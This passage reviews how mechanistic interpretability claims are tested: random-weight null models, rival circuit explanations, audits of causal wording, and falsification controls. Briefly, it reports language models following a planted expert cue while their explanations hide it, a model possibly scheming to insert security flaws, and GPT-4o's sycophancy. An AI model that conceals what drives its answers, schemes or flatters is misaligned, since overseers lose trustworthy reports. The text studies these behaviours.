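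Another response is to demand that the map generalise. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. The map may depend on every input and the network's exact response to it, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. This weakens the theorem as an objection to practical work. But the experiments on random networks measured IIA on held-out examples, and the maps still succeeded, so an ordinary held-out test does not solve the problem. A more demanding test would use different kinds of sentences. A map that had itself learned to recognise the order of names in one set of templates might fail on another, while a variable that the network really uses should still work.

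A third response is to count the map's complexity against it. The same issue arose in the dispute about probes, where a large probe could score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Voita and Titov's code length both have natural counterparts here, and Sutter and colleagues report that other researchers have already used control tasks this way. Sutter and colleagues are not optimistic about finding a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, since the research on probing never settled on one.

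Even without a rule for weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, researchers can make progress by testing the same map on a null model, such as the same network with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly the same before and after training, so its score was no evidence about what the model had learned. The linear map's score improved greatly with training. That improvement is better evidence than either map's final accuracy, although it doesn't rule out a different algorithm whose score would have improved just as much.

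### What the notation leaves out

Both formats make a claim's structure explicit. The graph shows the algorithm's variables and how they depend on one another, and the map shows where they are in the network, so a critic can dispute a single node or edge instead of the whole account. Writing the claim down also forces researchers to make decisions that they could avoid in an informal account. For instance, Chan and colleagues had to decide whether two unimportant parts should receive activations from the same random input or from different ones. These are different claims, because using different inputs also breaks any correlation between the two parts.

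Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction also make the scope of a claim explicit, because each test needs a specified set of inputs and interventions. An account of induction heads that covers exact repetition might fail on a dataset where the heads also respond to similar tokens. Chan and colleagues leave the choice of dataset to the researcher, as part of specifying the behaviour.

Neither format includes a statement of how certain the result is. Geiger and colleagues allow approximate abstractions, in which the algorithm and the network match only partly, and IIA is one measure of how closely they match. But an IIA of 90% means that the two agreed in nine out of ten tests, not that the algorithm has a 90% chance of being correct. The percentage alone also doesn't show how many tests the researcher ran.

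The bracket experiments included estimates of sampling error. The loss was 0.52 ± 0.04 for the first hypothesis and 0.30 ± 0.03 for the second, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. These margins cover only the random choice of strings and swaps. A different dataset might still reverse the ranking, and an algorithm nobody proposed might have scored just as well.

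## Networks whose answer is known: false and rival explanations

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew the right explanation in advance, so researchers couldn't check whether a high-scoring explanation was correct. They can check this better in networks that have no mechanism to find, networks with a mechanism that someone built in, and networks small enough for a computer to try every explanation.

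### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content.

The mistake was to test many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here and keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

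*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages each layer's activations over each sentence, and finds the directions along which these averages vary most. Some of these directions correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

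These two findings are false in different ways. The correlations are individually weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe's success is real, and more data would make it look even more significant. Only the conclusion that the network has learned something about sentiment is false. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average activation contains traces of words such as "awful", which the probe can use.

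### Comparing with random weights

To test that conclusion, researchers need a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. They can run the whole analysis on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 4%. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 5%.

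*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of linear probe, with 100 random copies each.

| Property | Trained network | What is random in the null model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | All weights | All layers beat guessing, but none clearly beats the null model |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the null model |
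| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | All layers, but not the token vectors | The last layers beat the null model |

The sentiment result shows that beating chance is the wrong standard for this claim. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers and the test used only 1,000 sentences.

In the third experiment, the null model keeps the trained token vectors, which explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowers this to about 38%. Comparing the trained network with this null model therefore measures what the trained layers add to the geographic information already in the token vectors. Measuring what the whole network had learned would have required a null model with random token vectors too.

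Shuffling the labels would not have shown that the BERT had random weights. Shuffling destroys the relation between the text and its sentiment, so a probe on that BERT's activations would still do better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also use random labels to test the probe. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights tests whether training made a difference.

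### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one random version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors, and the third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent identity.

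The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. In the main test, Llama was given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. For Pythia 6.9B, the AUROC was about the same whether the weights were trained or random, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

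A correction for multiple tests wouldn't help here either, because the descriptions do predict the features' activations. A random network gives each token the same starting vector every time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "store". The description "the word 'store'" then gets a high score, even though the network has computed nothing interesting.

Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. The trained models' features therefore differed from those of the random models, but the standard scores did not show this. Heap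 and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned in training.

Other studies have separated trained networks from random ones more successfully. Heap and colleagues cite one on single-layer transformers and another on models trained on chess games. They suggest that language is a special case because a word or concept is usually rare in text, so it already has the sparse pattern that autoencoders are designed to find. In chess, by contrast, a useful concept need not be rare.

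### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Null models can show that a method finds mechanisms where there are none. To test whether it finds the right one, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the program has a known place in the network. These weights look quite unlike trained ones. InterpBench instead is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. Training penalised them when an interchange intervention gave a different answer from the program's, or when a component outside the intended circuit affected the output.

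Circuit searches have had mixed success on networks whose circuits are known. Three algorithms recovered Miller and colleagues' compiled circuit perfectly once the ablations matched. But on the small trained network with a known name-task circuit, the four gradient methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81.

That is well above chance, but the proposed circuit can still be very inaccurate. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 edges belong to the true circuit, and a cut-off keeps 80% of them along with 30% of the others, which is possible with an AUROC of about 0.8. The proposed circuit would then have 40 correct edges and 285 wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would keep fewer wrong edges but also lose more correct ones.

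Even when researchers know the program built into a network, other explanations might pass the same tests, and researchers have to search for them to find out.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues did this for MLPs small enough that a computer could list the possibilities. Their first example, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, computes exclusive-or perfectly.

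A search of every subnetwork, each tested with all other neurons and connections removed, found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. A second search looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels agreed with the activations. It found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested only two of the 56 suitable formulas for exclusive-or at this depth. They found 159 places in the network where one of the two achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, with at least one place for each.

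As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second search. The circuit counts are too low because the larger experiments skipped circuits that included most of the network.

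Some of the rivals included in the totals are similar to each other. Two circuits count separately even if they share most of their neurons. The labels also have to be logic gates, even where another description might be better. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the number of its two inputs that are on. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2, it is an AND gate. If the later neurons are consistent with either label, these count as two explanations, though "counts the active inputs" would cover both. Such similarities cannot account for all the rivals, since the two algorithms in the second search have different intermediate steps and both passed an interventional test.

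### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm a network uses for modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers this way, with 59 in place of 12.

Many of these networks arrange the numbers on circles, with the number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* sets the spacing. Earlier work had found what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because

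$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Attention can carry out such a multiplication. The logit for each possible answer *c* is then proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. The line from the centre through this point is the same for all pairs with the same sum, so the network only needs to work out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP layer to compute. The logit is proportional to

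$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings.

Both kinds of network can add perfectly, but the sizes of their logits show which algorithm they use, because only the pizza formula makes the right answer's logit depend on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed, uniform attention to one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

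They also calculated how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, as a share of its overall variation. This was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second, as expected if the first used the pizza algorithm and the second the clock. As they gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher attention strength. Other algorithms are also possible, since only 34.31% of the single-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers on circles.

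Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are really one algorithm. They downloaded one network of each kind from the original study and examined the inputs to the neurons in the MLP layer. A neuron's input is approximately cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ), where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal, the input can be rewritten as

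$$\cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

Every neuron with the same *w* then receives a mixture of the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation across such a group of neurons. Under the clock account, attention should already have multiplied the coordinates, but apparently it hadn't.

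*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks in the same way. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, for example about four apart, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one number. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

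The new measurements are good evidence against the clock account of what attention computes. The two networks' logits still differ, however, so the networks may share a first step but use its result differently. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we require when describing an algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite another disagreement about a network trained on simple mathematics. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, each gave a seemingly valid account of the same model on the same task, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other.

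### Two causes of rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to distinguish between them, as with the probes for truth and the word "not". The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so an account of any one of them passes a test of sufficiency.

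The paper illustrates overdetermination with a version of the earlier OR case. The network copies its input *X* to two nodes, A and B, and outputs A OR B. An explanation is a circuit containing A, B or both, and any node outside the circuit is set to 0. The table shows the network's output and the output each circuit predicts.

| Test | Network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
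| *X* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, but A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, but B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are the usual test of circuit faithfulness, and all three circuits pass it. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. That preference also rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only one that predicts every row.

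The two problems therefore need different remedies. To address underspecification, researchers can restrict the allowed explanations, for example to small circuits, or collect data that distinguish the rivals. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as those in the last two rows. If an explanation fits every test exactly, adding tests can only reduce the number of others that also fit.

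In this example, we knew where to intervene. A large network may have backup pathways that are active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Interchange interventions do not guarantee a unique explanation either, since two algorithms perfectly matched Méloux and colleagues' network.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that rival explanations are harmless as long as they are useful. If someone wants to predict or control a network's behaviour, an explanation that lets them do so may be enough, even if another would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues read the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' "illusion" in this way. A direction that activates a dormant pathway misrepresents the network's normal mechanism, but it can still be used to control the output.

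In the two-node network, any of the three circuits can be used to predict the output on ordinary inputs. But someone who believes the circuit is only A, and removes A to stop the behaviour, will find that it continues. So anyone who calls an explanation useful has to say what it is useful for. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a practical measure doesn't by itself show when that success will carry over to new conditions. They ask researchers to report the rival explanations that remain, but don't require them to settle on one.

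Another response is to choose the best of the rivals by the standards that scientists use elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such standards from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, because they regard them as signs that an explanation is true. They give particular weight to three:

- Simplicity, which may mean few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
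- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to observations that were unavailable when someone proposed it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the choice, since in their experiments it did not narrow the candidates to one. They ask why we should reject an entirely different account just because it needs one more node. Fruitfulness seems more promising, because applying it requires new observations that can separate the rivals. In the two-node example, the interventions on A and B would provide such observations.

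*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that those who believe a network runs one particular algorithm need evidence that singles it out. If several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two-node network under the usual test, that would mean reporting that either pathway is enough, rather than naming one. Researchers with a more practical aim still need null models, because a method can also seem useful by chance.

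Some rival explanations may be impossible to tell apart with any evidence. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Such rivals would do no practical harm, since no intervention could distinguish them. The rival circuits in the two-node network are different, because an intervention could distinguish them.

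### From toy networks to large ones

A network that computes exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has to handle an enormous range of text with the same weights, which may rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no further significant change beyond four.

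Size had the opposite effect, as the rising medians show. They also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons before a narrow final part. The final part alone had 3,209 circuits that reproduced its results. If the first part has any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They did not establish that the first part has one, and the task is still very simple.

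Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so the counts from small networks cannot be applied to one, but their causes do seem to be present in large networks. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters has several pathways to the same answer. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights were harder to tell from trained ones in the larger models. Méloux and colleagues accept that large networks may have fewer rival explanations, but they think that anyone who relies on this has to demonstrate it.

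## How papers word their claims, and templates for stating them

Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes" can suggest more than an experiment has established. To estimate how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers (2021 to 2026) with the methods behind them.

### Comparing verbs with methods

Each claim was rated twice on Pearl's scale (association, intervention, counterfactual), once for the level of evidence its method can provide and once for the level its wording suggests. The table gives examples of each level.

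| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, sparse autoencoder features | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method. "The model encodes grammatical number" has a gap of two levels if the only evidence is a probe.

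Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level in 76 claims and two levels in 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the strong wording. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers, though there were only seven applied papers.

The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models classify all the claims using the same written instructions. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, this time working from a single fixed prompt,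 found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims.

Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that agreement should exceed 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The models' agreement was 0.66 on the methods but only 0.56 on the wording. The confidence interval doesn't account for this disagreement about what the words mean.

The 53.5% is also not an estimate for the whole field, because Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods and did not stratify the sample. Under their strict rules, "may encode" counts as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that there is only one, although authors may mean the circuit they found. Without the 12 gaps that rest only on such conventions, the rate falls to 47%.

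The rate measures what a reader could take from the wording, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly say that it is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper with such gaps described "fully" reverse-engineering an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings.

Even Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" in two ways. They treat it as a counterfactual claim in their audit, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. By the checklist, a probing paper that uses this verb has no gap between its claim and its evidence. They also class interchange interventions as interventional evidence in the audit but as counterfactual evidence in the checklist.

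### Whether patching gives counterfactual evidence

The audit also finds a gap when authors ablate a component and call it necessary. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about one input and say it requires a structural model, which patching alone does not provide.

In their example, a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". They ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps:

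1. Use the observed run to infer its background conditions.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Work out the result under the same background conditions.

In a deterministic network, the background conditions are just the weights and the prompt, so rerunning the prompt with the Colosseum activations completes all three steps. Joshi and colleagues, however, say that patching performs only the second.

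*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its input distribution as a structural causal model whose variables are the activations. On this view, the network itself is the structural model that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

They list one open question as when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two coincide for the effect of a specified activation change on the logits whenever the patched run uses the original input. For a claim about sampled words, the patched run must also use the same random noise.

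Joshi and colleagues are right that an average effect doesn't show what happens on a particular input. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4 on half the sentences and raises it by 4 on the rest. The average effect is zero, although the head matters on every sentence. A large average effect can also hide sentences on which the head makes no difference. Reporting individual results, such as the share of sentences on which ablation reverses the preference, solves this problem. Researchers already have these results because they need them to compute the average.

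A claim of necessity also has to specify what stays fixed, because a researcher can compute more than one counterfactual. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and let the other heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%. If they had held the other heads at their original outputs, the logit difference would have fallen by the name movers' entire direct contribution.

Counterfactuals about human concepts are harder, because the researcher first has to decide which change to the activations removes a concept and nothing else. For example, removing parts of speech from BERT's activations with iterative projection and with LEACE led to different conclusions about which layer depends on them most.

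The same problem arises with concepts in the prompt. To find out whether a chatbot would have refused a less toxic request, someone has to write that request, and the new version may also differ in length, topic or politeness. Rerunning the network shows the correct output for any given version, but choosing the right version requires a further model of how toxicity relates to a text's other properties.

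The audit's counterfactual level also includes claims of uniqueness, such as calling something "the circuit". Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a problem of identifiability. That seems more accurate, because counterfactual results for individual inputs don't rule out other circuits either.

### Unstated assumptions

In a different audit, Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a paper's evidence would support its causal claim. For patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

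In one review of ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions, and three more partly did so. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were mainly about how such scores can mislead.

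Lin and Liu selected these papers deliberately, and a single coder classified them. In a second audit, two coders classified 30 papers using only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They found no section on identification assumptions either, but an abstract could hardly contain one, so this result is weak evidence about the full papers. The table shows how often the coders agreed.

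| What they classified | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Tests that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Use of a score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the disclosure of assumptions, chance would give about 42% agreement. The coders' agreement was 15 percentage points higher, which is 26% of the 58 points between chance and perfect agreement.

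Lin and Liu take this low figure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also mean that the categories are unclear or that abstracts contain too little information. On the last question in the table, Lin and Liu count either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolve disagreements.

Lin and Liu are also too harsh on Wang and colleagues. They record no test that could have refuted the claim about the name-task circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness and reported a large failure. Lin and Liu also fault them for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

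### Templates for a claim

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify each claim's estimand, its intervention class (the set of changes to the network that it covers) and its equivalence class (the rival explanations that remain). How small the equivalence class needs to be depends on the purpose. Steering may only require identifying a subspace that several related concepts share, but editing a piece of knowledge requires separating its individual elements.

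Their checklist has seven entries based on these demands. The table shows the completed checklist for the circuit in GPT-2 small, using results from Wang and colleagues and Miller and colleagues.

| Entry | The name-task circuit |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average logit difference over sentences from the 15 templates, with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by its mean over sentences with three unrelated names |
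| Level of the method | Intervention |
| Level of the claim | Intervention: "under this ablation, the 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference" |
| Does the method reach the claim's level? | Yes |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other circuits that do as well on this measure, including one with 13 heads that comes even closer to the full network |
| Robustness | The score depends on the ablation: removing edges instead of heads gives a median well over 100% |
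| Scope | GPT-2 small, these templates, names of one token, all MLP layers running; not sentences that repeat both names |

The result is much narrower than "GPT-2 small finds the indirect object with these 26 heads", but each part of it has direct support.

Lin and Liu's protocol puts more weight on assumptions. It has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
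2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For circuits found by patching, they suggest three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not activate a parallel one, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. The completeness test showed that the first assumption fails for the name task. Under the fifth requirement, the authors would have to say that the circuit is only part of the mechanism, but an author could fill in Joshi and colleagues' checklist without mentioning this failure.

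*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a more mathematical template. It describes a study by a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The loss of an explanation *e* is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),\,S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question *q* and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest loss, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

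For example, in the earlier network with two redundant nodes, A and B, the admissible explanations are A alone, B alone, and both together. *D* is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the questions cover only the two ordinary inputs, all three explanations have a loss of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If the questions also include setting A or B to 1 by hand, and all four are equally likely, A alone and B alone each have a loss of 1/4. Using both nodes still gives a loss of 0, so that is now the single best explanation.

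Familiar scores fit the same pattern. Probe accuracy uses observational questions and allows only linear maps as explanations. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the loss when every interchange is equally likely.

The template doesn't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it makes the choice visible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expects authors to be able to say what they chose, but not to write out the notation. It also asks for the lowest loss that any admissible explanation achieves, because even the best of them may still be poor.

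### Controls that could refute a claim

Stating a claim precisely doesn't ensure that its test is demanding. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes comparing every positive result with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the variable in question. What counts is the difference:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on the variable and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of the control.

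Eftekharizadeh applied this to language models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came after a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert (in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models tested, and 6.4% for the other). Eftekharizadeh wanted to find out whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the information about the expert's choice.

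Each kind of evidence needs its own control:

| Evidence | Control |
|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Other components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes the output | Patching from a run with a different cue, or with a neutral sentence of the same length |
| A direction predicts which option the expert chose | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

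None of the results in the three main models passed its control. In the most striking case, a direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 and had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would have accepted the result, but a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

A fourth model passed on one measure. However, the intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both of these alternative explanations.

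Under this standard, passing the control is necessary for a causal claim but not sufficient. If the control fails, the causal claim is "not established", because the explanation could use the information through an untested pathway. Eftekharizadeh also fixed each method and decision rule before looking at the final test data, to rule out trying methods until one passed.

### Reviewing claims after publication

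*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that authors and peer reviewers cannot do all this checking by themselves. It opens with two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

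Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and remain open to revision. They cite as precedents GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and MIAME, a minimum standard for reporting some genetic experiments.

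The platform would also link each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them. Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to grade the claims. For example, if a claim requires two independent assumptions with probabilities of 80% and 70%, the chance that both hold is 56%. The accuracy of that figure depends on the two estimates and on whether the assumptions are in fact independent. They also want humans to verify the results.

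This is still only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need active users, whom they have not yet recruited. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive test, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### Judging by usefulness

Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has adopted this approach. It thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it prefers goals that do not require near-complete understanding. One such goal is to monitor a model for misuse with a probe that takes little compute to run.

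This view is persuasive for such a monitor. Its users need to know how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises, and they can learn both without knowing whether the model uses the probe's direction. But Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls for an estimate of uncertainty.

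Another of Google DeepMind's goals does require a causal claim. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the team wants to determine whether the model was scheming or merely confused. The team hopes to gather evidence about this incident, which is a narrower task than proving that the model is safe in general, but it still concerns what caused the action. Because "scheming" is a human concept, it is also still difficult to choose which activations correspond to it.

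Potts defends the search for deeper theories, comparing AI without them to epidemiology without genetics. He also concedes that interpretability has contributed little to safety so far. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it.

### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They want to define when a model is interpretable to a particular person by listing what has to stay the same under certain transformations. They propose four conditions:

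- **Inference equivariance.** Translating an input into the person's terms and predicting the output from their mental model gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance.** A much smaller summary of the input keeps all the information relevant to the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation keeps each concept attached to the same objects. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" does not.
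- **Structural invariance.** The model has a form that the person can reason about. Someone who can reason only about linear relationships will not understand a quadratic one.

Equivariance is the basic condition, but checking it directly is usually impossible. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. The second condition makes the check manageable by replacing the input with its summary. The third excludes a decision tree that works on raw pixels, because single pixels are not concepts that people use.

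These conditions are more useful for designing a model than for testing a claim about an existing one. In the name task, for example, two rules give the right name on every template sentence, so equivariance on those sentences cannot distinguish between them. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting a model's outputs is not enough to understand its internal behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues see symmetries as complementary to identifiability, but raise two objections to the symmetry framework. It does not explain how violating a symmetry leads to specific failures of existing methods. It also favours structure that people already find natural, so researchers who use it could overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but matches no human concept.

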